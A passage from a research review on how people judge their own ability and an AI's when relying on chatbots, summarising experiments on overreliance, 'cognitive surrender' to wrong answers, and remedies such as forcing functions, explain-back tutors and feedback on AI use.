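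*Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* also found low sensitivity in people who received guidance from either an AI or humans. Their meta-d′, which is zero when confidence gives no indication of whether a judgment is right, was 0.13 with AI guidance and 0.09 with human guidance. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely, so there is no sign that people were worse at recognizing their own errors with AI guidance than with human guidance.

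None of these results shows how much people would gain from better sensitivity alone. The explanations changed both average confidence and sensitivity. A cleaner test would give people accurate information about which cases they usually get wrong, without changing their overall opinion of themselves or the AI.

### Overrating the AI

Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, studied both beliefs in a task more like ordinary chatbot use. They asked 200 people in the US to plan four events, such as a camping trip, and offered them a plan written by GPT-4 for each one. Participants chose to see the plan for 81% of the events. They were more likely to do so when they had confidence in AI and less likely when they had confidence in themselves. Among those who saw the plan, both beliefs also predicted how closely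 they copied it.

These results fit the rule, but they are correlations. Someone who dislikes planning might rate herself low, rate the AI high and ask for help, without either rating causing her to ask. How much each of the two beliefs matters may also vary. Tankelevitch and colleagues describe a chess experiment in which only players' confidence in themselves significantly predicted how much they relied on AI.

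In a second experiment with 300 people, the researchers randomly chose who would receive AI plans for two of the events. Receiving a plan increased people's confidence in the AI. Colombatto and colleagues conclude that it also increased self-confidence, but the evidence is weak. Once the analysis adjusted for people's initial confidence, average self-confidence after the task was the same with and without a plan. The plan seems to have raised self-confidence among people who started with little and lowered it among those who started with a lot (p = 0.042 for this pattern). It had no effect on how confident people felt before planning a later event alone.

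The researchers had secretly removed three important steps from each AI plan. People who received these plans included 18% of the missing steps in their own, compared with 25% for people who worked alone. The AI's plan therefore made people more likely to leave out steps they might have thought of themselves. This is experimental evidence of a downside of reliance, but it doesn't show that anyone overrated the AI. People who received AI plans also wrote more complete plans overall, covering 56% of the steps in a model answer compared with 44%. GPT-4 did the scoring, however, and may have favoured plans that resembled its own.

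People can overrate an AI partly because of how it behaves. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* reports that people attribute inflated confidence to AI systems, and that expected accuracy and decision speed influence these judgments. A quick answer may therefore seem more certain than it is. Whether this leads people to follow more wrong answers is a separate question.

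### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) deliberately gave people wrong answers. They call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a specific task, such as using a calculator to do a sum, but keeps control of her reasoning.

Three experiments with 1,372 people used puzzles that tempt people to give a quick wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20.

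In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could ask GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| AI available and correct | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

Access to an AI that gave wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points. People consulted it on only about half of the puzzles, so the drop on those puzzles was probably nearly twice as large. This is clear experimental evidence that wrong advice can replace right answers people would have given alone.

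Those who consulted the chatbot gave its wrong answer 80% of the time, but it wasn't responsible for all of those errors, since many people would have made the same tempting mistake alone. The students in Ren's study accepted wrong recommendations less often, 62% of the time, or 40% if they also had to answer reflection questions.

It is harder to say whether these people decided badly. The chatbot was right about half the time, and people working alone were right 46% of the time, so always following it would have worked slightly better than never following it. Participants didn't know that the researchers had made it give some wrong answers, and they had good reason to expect it to solve short puzzles. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice. The stronger criticism is that people could have checked many of the answers in seconds, as with the bat-and-ball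 problem.

How often people follow advice also can't show how much they thought about it. Someone might accept a wrong answer without reading it, or because they read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave's term "surrender" covers only the first case.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, while their average accuracy rose only from 46% to roughly 51%. If we read the confidence ratings as percentages, overconfidence grew by about six points. In the second law-school experiment, by contrast, people overestimated their scores equally with and without AI. The results may differ because the chatbot in Shaw and Nave's experiment was wrong far more often than people would normally expect.

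People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to do so. Both findings are correlations. The researchers measured trust after the puzzles, so people may have reported more trust because they had followed the chatbot and thought they had done well.

In the second experiment, some people had only 30 seconds per puzzle. The time limit lowered accuracy, but there was no reliable sign that it made people worse at telling good advice from bad. Those with a time limit followed wrong advice 72% of the time, and those without one 75%. In the third experiment, paying people for right answers and giving them feedback after each puzzle did not remove the effect of wrong advice.

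### What chatbot users have to judge

In these experiments, the researchers chose the task and often the prompt. Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that everyday use of generative AI requires more monitoring and control than choosing between two answers. They describe three points at which users can go wrong.

When writing a prompt, a user has to state goals that she could otherwise leave vague. Someone emailing a senior colleague may adopt the right tone without thinking, but she may have to tell a chatbot which tone to use. She may also need to break the job into smaller parts.

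When a user gets a poor reply, she has to work out why. Her prompt may have been unclear, the task may be beyond the system, or she may have been unlucky, since the same prompt can produce different replies. If she blames the system for a vague prompt, she will underrate its accuracy and may stop using it for work it could do. If she blames her prompt when the task is too hard for the system, she may keep rewriting it without success. In one study, people avoided effective ways of prompting even after an interviewer had demonstrated them.

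A user evaluating an AI's reply needs to know how good she is at spotting errors, which may differ from how good she is at doing the task. She might write clear reports but be bad at noticing what is missing from someone else's. Long replies also take effort to check. Tankelevitch and colleagues cite research by Ackerman in which people settled for answers they were less sure of when a problem took longer, and they suggest that long outputs may similarly discourage careful checking.

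A user also has to decide whether to use AI for a task at all, and whether it fits into the rest of her work. Some programmers turned off a coding assistant's automatic suggestions because they interrupted their thinking, but still asked it for help with repetitive code. Others spent time repairing its suggestions and then abandoned them. Even a user who judges each suggestion correctly can lose time by using AI for a task she should have done without it.

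The account doesn't establish how much poor self-monitoring contributes to these problems. The systems of the time gave users little feedback on their prompts, so even someone with excellent self-knowledge could have struggled. Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) applied the account to health information in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, asking 15 people to think aloud while they questioned GPT-4o. Such a study can identify demands that users face, but 15 people are too few to estimate how common each one is.

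In 2024, Tankelevitch and colleagues pointed out that research on generative AI lacked experiments that both measured and changed users' confidence in themselves. Colombatto and colleagues only partly filled this gap, because they measured users' self-confidence but varied the advice instead.

### When belief and reliance come apart

Experiments show that wrong advice lowers accuracy, that an incomplete AI plan leads people to omit steps, and that explanations can reduce overconfidence and increase delegation. The evidence that overrating oneself causes underreliance is indirect, because no experiment described here changed only how people rate themselves. The evidence that overrating the AI causes overreliance is mostly correlational. Poor sensitivity lowers accuracy as a matter of arithmetic, but how much it does so in practice depends on the person, the task and the AI.

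People can also badly misjudge themselves without relying too much on AI. In the law-school experiments, participants overestimated their scores, and many copied GPT-4o's answers. But GPT-4o did better alone than people did without it. For most of them, copying was a better choice than working alone, and learning their true scores would not have given them a reason to stop copying.

People can also rely on AI too much without overrating it. They may keep using a chatbot out of habit, which could explain why people who had started with AI chose it more often for later tasks. Or they may judge an AI plan accurately as a whole but fail to ask what it leaves out.

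People can rely too little on an AI even when they think it is better than they are, as the estate agents did. Those who saw no explanations expected the AI to be about ten points more accurate than themselves, yet they chose to make 59% of the predictions on their own. Some may have felt unusually sure about particular flats. Others may have preferred to make the decision themselves, in which case a more accurate view of their own ability would not have been enough to make them delegate.

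## What improves people's self-assessment

An accurate view of their own ability can help people use AI well, though it may not be enough to make estate agents delegate. Koch cites a study by Ma and colleagues in which better-calibrated self-confidence led people to rely on AI more rationally and improved their results with it. However, Colombatto and colleagues note that researchers have done relatively little work on how to improve this calibration.

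A remedy can also seem to work just by making everyone less sure. Suppose a student is 80% sure of her answers on average and gets 70% right. A warning that AI makes mistakes lowers her confidence in every answer by ten points. Her bias falls to zero, but she is no better at finding her mistakes. Her AUC is unchanged because her ratings are still in the same order. A classmate who judged himself accurately before the warning now underrates himself by ten points. To detect this, researchers need to measure performance as well as confidence. They also need either a rating for every answer or separate results for people who overestimated and underestimated themselves.

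Few tests of remedies meet this standard, and some never measure how well people think they did. Some remedies make people think before they accept an answer, while others make them test their understanding, show them how they have been using the AI, or change what the AI displays.

### Thinking before accepting an answer

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt people so that they think about a problem instead of just accepting advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them with 199 people. Participants saw pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replaced it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrates. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested replacements and explained them. Some participants saw its suggestion at once. The forcing functions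 made participants give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw it.

| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Difficulty of the task, from 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Complexity of the system, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

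Forcing functions reduced overreliance but barely changed overall accuracy. The AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals, and people's accuracy on those rose by 19 points, which alone would have raised the total by almost five points. The total rose by only one, which implies that people did about five points worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%). They had become warier of good advice as well as bad, but their response to bad advice changed much more, so this was not just a general loss of trust.

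Buçinca and colleagues did not ask participants how well they thought they had done, so their experiment can't show whether forcing functions improve self-assessment. Fisher and Oppenheimer's experiments provide the best evidence that they might. These experiments did not use chatbots, but people judged themselves more accurately when help came late or only on request.

People found the system more complex with forcing functions, though they didn't find the task harder. Forcing functions clearly made the system less popular only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. These people trusted the AI less and were less keen to use it often when it had a forcing function.

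These people also seemed to benefit most. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers that named both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others it rose from 3% to 6%, which may be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could therefore widen the gap between the two groups. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second), so the evidence for an uneven benefit is mixed.

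Newer tests use text from chatbots. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o produced for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. The researchers planted an error in three of the plans. Before giving their final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind one of the steps. A second group had to imagine what would happen if the most important step changed or failed. A third group did both, and the rest just clicked "Proceed".

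In the direct comparisons, none of the exercises was significantly better than the "Proceed" button at helping people notice errors or avoid false alarms. People who looked for assumptions did better than those who imagined a failed step. Those who did both found the exercises most helpful but did not do significantly better than anyone else. The groups reported similar workloads.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, appears to show that looking for assumptions cut the odds of a correct verdict by more than half compared with clicking "Proceed". But it also implies that people did better on the tasks with planted errors, when they actually did worse. The researchers may have accidentally swapped the codes for right and wrong verdicts. If so, looking for assumptions helped people reach correct verdicts.

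Ren's reflection questions are a more promising example, because they led students to accept fewer wrong recommendations and took only a little extra time. But they left students slightly underconfident, so they improved students' decisions without clearly improving their self-assessment.

### Testing one's own understanding

People can also check their understanding after the AI has answered. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with three versions that made users do more of the thinking. The 85 participants were students and recent graduates at European universities. Each used one of the four chatbots, all running on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, to learn an academic concept and solve a coin-weighing puzzle.

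- With future-self explanations, the chatbot answered and then asked users to explain the answer back in their own words. It corrected any misunderstandings.
- With contrastive learning, it offered counterarguments and plausible wrong alternatives for users to respond to.
- With guided hints, it led users through the problem in small steps, and they could see the solution only after trying for themselves.

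After each task, participants rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded. On the concept task, users of the ordinary chatbot rated themselves at 4.65 and scored 1.90 out of 3. People who had explained the concept back rated themselves at 4.32 and scored 2.36.

If we convert both scales to percentages, with 0% as the lowest possible rating or score and 100% as the highest, users of the ordinary chatbot rated themselves at 91% and scored 63%. The people who explained back rated themselves at 83% and scored 79%. Their gap was 4 points instead of 28. About two thirds of that improvement came from better answers and the rest from lower ratings, which is more encouraging than a fall in confidence alone.

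The conversion is crude, however, because someone who rates her understanding at 5 isn't necessarily predicting full marks. The difference in scores could also be due to chance (p = 0.07 after correction for multiple comparisons). Two group averages can match even if many individuals misjudge themselves, so the result doesn't show that people could tell which parts they had understood.

Guided hints produced the largest learning gain. On the coin puzzle, people with hints scored 1.14 standard deviations higher than users of the ordinary chatbot, a large and statistically significant difference. Their advantage on the concept task was smaller and may have been due to chance. Eleftheriou and colleagues describe explaining back as the more demanding approach, but overall workload ratings did not differ significantly between the four versions. Explaining back took little work, since people did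 it only about once per task.

The three new versions also gave shorter answers than the ordinary chatbot, usually one or two paragraphs, and offered summaries and quizzes. Either difference might have improved learning or made people more aware of what they didn't know. A fairer comparison would give every group answers of the same length and the same extra tools.

In *Rethinking AI-assisted writing instruction*, Dai (2026) tried a longer course of self-testing with 120 English majors at a Chinese university. The students wrote four essays over six weeks, the first and last without AI. For the second and third, they could revise their drafts using feedback from Claude Sonnet 4. One of the four groups also practiced predicting their scores. These students studied sample essays of different quality, predicted the score for their own essay, compared it with the teachers' score and noted whether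 they tended to guess too high or too low. Each round took 10 to 15 minutes. Another group learned how to evaluate and apply the AI's feedback, and a third received both kinds of training.

| Training | Average error in predicted score, out of 100 | Predictions more than 5 points too high | Improvement from first to final draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2 | 23% | 3.1 points |
| Using feedback | 4.4 | 33% | 6.1 points |
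| Predicting scores | 2.3 | 5% | 4.6 points |
| Both | 4.6 | 30% | 7.9 points |

Students who trained only in predicting scores judged their essays most accurately, but they had also been the most accurate before the training. Dai adjusted for this and reports that the training still helped. But students who received both kinds of training were no more accurate than those who received none. On average, the two groups that practised predicting were off by about 3.4 points out of 100, compared with 4.3 for the two groups that didn't. This difference of less than one point is weak support for the training.

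Perhaps learning two skills at once left students too little attention for judging themselves. The results also show that writing and self-assessment can improve separately. Training in using feedback roughly doubled the improvement between drafts but did not help students judge their own scores more accurately.

Showing people their results is a more direct remedy, and it lowered inflated ratings in the lending experiment by Chromik and colleagues and in the experiments with answer keys. But lower ratings are an improvement only for people who had overrated themselves, and corrected practice questions can backfire for people who had underestimated themselves, as He and colleagues found.

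The results also have to come from the task people are judging themselves on. People who want to know how well they write without a chatbot need to write an essay alone from time to time and have someone else mark it.

### Feedback on one's own use of AI

A chatbot can show people how much of the work they have handed over, instead of testing them. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues tried this in August 2026, in the fractions experiment with 704 people. Participants practised on ten problems and then took a six-question test without AI. Those with an assistant got guidance by default and the full answer only if they asked for it. They saw the correct solution after every practice problem, whether or not they had used the assistant.

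In two of the groups, people also read a short note after each problem. It described what they had asked the assistant to do, explained what this meant for their practice, and suggested something to notice about their understanding. For instance, a note could point out that the assistant had produced the working, so the person had practised reading a solution rather than finding one. The researchers told the AI that wrote the notes not to give advice, praise people or comment on whether an answer was right.

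Two groups, one of which also received the notes, earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

| | No AI | AI only | AI and notes | AI and reward | AI, notes and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems on which people asked for the full answer | – | 18% | 13% | 15% | 10% |
| Score on the unaided test | 65% | 62% | 67% | 58% | 64% |
| Underestimate of test score, out of 6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
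| AUC on the test | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Mental effort during practice, from 1 to 9 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 7.5 |

Averaged over the groups with and without the reward, the notes reduced requests for full answers by 5 percentage points and raised test scores by 5. The drop in requests is fairly clear, but the gain in scores is less certain because its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 10.7 points. Maier and colleagues count the gain as significant because they had predicted it and used a one-sided test. People who read the notes did about as well as those who had practised without AI.

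The reward made people use the assistant less but did not improve their scores. The notes seem to have changed how people used the assistant. After asking for one full answer, people without notes asked for the next one 70% of the time, compared with 56% for people with notes. Mental effort was similar with the assistant alone and with the notes.

Participants predicted their test scores and then rated their confidence in each answer, so this experiment can distinguish better judgment from lower confidence. Neither measure differed significantly between the groups. The notes helped people practise but did not detectably improve how well they judged themselves.

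One possible reason is that there was little overconfidence to correct, since people in every group underestimated their scores. They may have done so because they had just compared ten of their own attempts with the correct solutions. The notes also described how people had worked rather than how good they were at fractions. A better test of the notes' effect on self-assessment would use a task on which people overestimate themselves and show the solutions to only half of the participants.

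Maier and colleagues found no sign that the notes worked better for people who enjoy thinking or who started out confident. But people who lacked those traits asked for full answers more often, so they may benefit most if such notes work outside the laboratory.

### Changing what the AI shows

Showing people when an AI is uncertain might help them judge its answers more accurately, as well as their own work when they copy those answers. Buçinca and colleagues tested a version that displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was uncertain, but people did no better with it than with the explanation alone. Steyvers and colleagues had more success with verbal statements of uncertainty, which helped people tell right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Displaying a percentage doesn't help if people ignore it or if it doesn't track the AI's mistakes.

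Shortening explanations is less promising, since in the same experiments it only lowered people's confidence. That can reduce overconfidence when an AI often makes mistakes, but it might make people doubt good answers from a highly accurate AI.

Records of who wrote what address a different error, forgetting which parts the AI wrote. HaLLMark, a research tool for writers, records and shows which parts of a text came from a language model. With this record, a writer could check a week later whether a sentence was hers, and could declare her AI use more accurately.

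But she couldn't learn from the record how well she could have written the text alone, and the experiments with answer keys suggest that people can overrate themselves even when they know where the answers came from. To test whether records also correct people's beliefs about how well they write alone, researchers could show half of a group of writers their records, ask everyone to predict the quality of their next unaided essay, and then have them write it.

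### AI literacy training

In the law-school experiments, people who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more. We can infer little from this weak correlation about whether teaching people how AI works would improve their self-assessment.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tested a tutorial in which people play the part of a language model in training. Participants predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose the response that would earn a higher reward. The researchers randomly assigned 274 US adults to this tutorial or to a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated purpose, or recommended particular hotels.

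The odds that the chatbot persuaded someone were 42% lower after the tutorial, though this result is barely significant (p = 0.045). The charity appeal also succeeded less often, so people may have become warier of all persuasion rather than better at spotting manipulation. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more on average to the charity ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no stated purpose ($43 against $61). This suggests they could tell the two appeals apart to some extent, but the comparison includes only people the chatbot had already persuaded.

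Fan and colleagues did not measure how accurately people judged their own work or understanding. Participants rated their AI literacy higher after the tutorial than after the video, at 55 against 51 out of a possible 70. These were self-ratings, so some participants may have learned more and others may only have felt more expert. A tutorial could therefore protect people from a persuasive chatbot and still leave them overestimating their own knowledge. Including an unaided test in the lessons would help show whether people had learned more or only felt more expert.

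### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured people within about an hour of the remedy. Maier and colleagues gave their unaided test straight after practice, and Fan and colleagues tested persuasion straight after the tutorial. Dai followed students for six weeks, but those in the prediction groups were still predicting and comparing their scores at the final essay, so the study can't show whether they would have stayed accurate after stopping.

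Earlier evidence suggests the benefits can fade. The illusion of explanatory depth partly returned within a week, and people whose overconfidence had fallen after unaided tests became overconfident again when they were given a second answer key. People who use a chatbot every day get the equivalent of a new answer key each time, so they may need regular reminders of what they can do alone.

### Why the error may stay in place

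Users have reasons to avoid such reminders. When the AI was wrong, participants in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment did worse with the designs they liked and trusted more. Eleftheriou and colleagues warn that people may abandon a tool that makes them feel slower or less clever, even if it gives them a truer picture of what they know. One of their participants said the ordinary chatbot made things go faster and used fewer "brain cells".

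Participants' ratings of trust and overall experience did not differ significantly between the ordinary chatbot and the three more demanding versions. But the participants were in a study and used each tool for less than an hour, and a student with a deadline the next morning might be less patient.

People also have limited time and attention. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that users may accept an answer without checking it when a task demands more than they can process. That may be sensible for a trivial email, where the user would have little reason to explain the email back or read a note about her writing practice.

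Vendors may have similar reasons to leave these remedies out. If people prefer a chatbot that answers at once and makes them feel capable, a company that adds delays and tests could lose them to a competitor. This is an inference from users' preferences, since none of these studies examined how companies make such decisions. Maier and colleagues note that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do offer learning modes that ask guiding questions. But students have to choose these modes, and research the paper cites found that students may get around restrictions when an unrestricted assistant is available. Withholding answers can also discourage weaker students.

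Maier and colleagues suggest that ordinary chatbots could instead show feedback on AI use by default, because the feedback doesn't stop anyone from getting an answer. For example, a chatbot could tell a student that it has just solved five problems of the same kind for her and offer her another to try alone. A company could turn this feature on for a random half of its users, then compare the two groups on how many people kept using the chatbot and how accurately they predicted what they could do without it.
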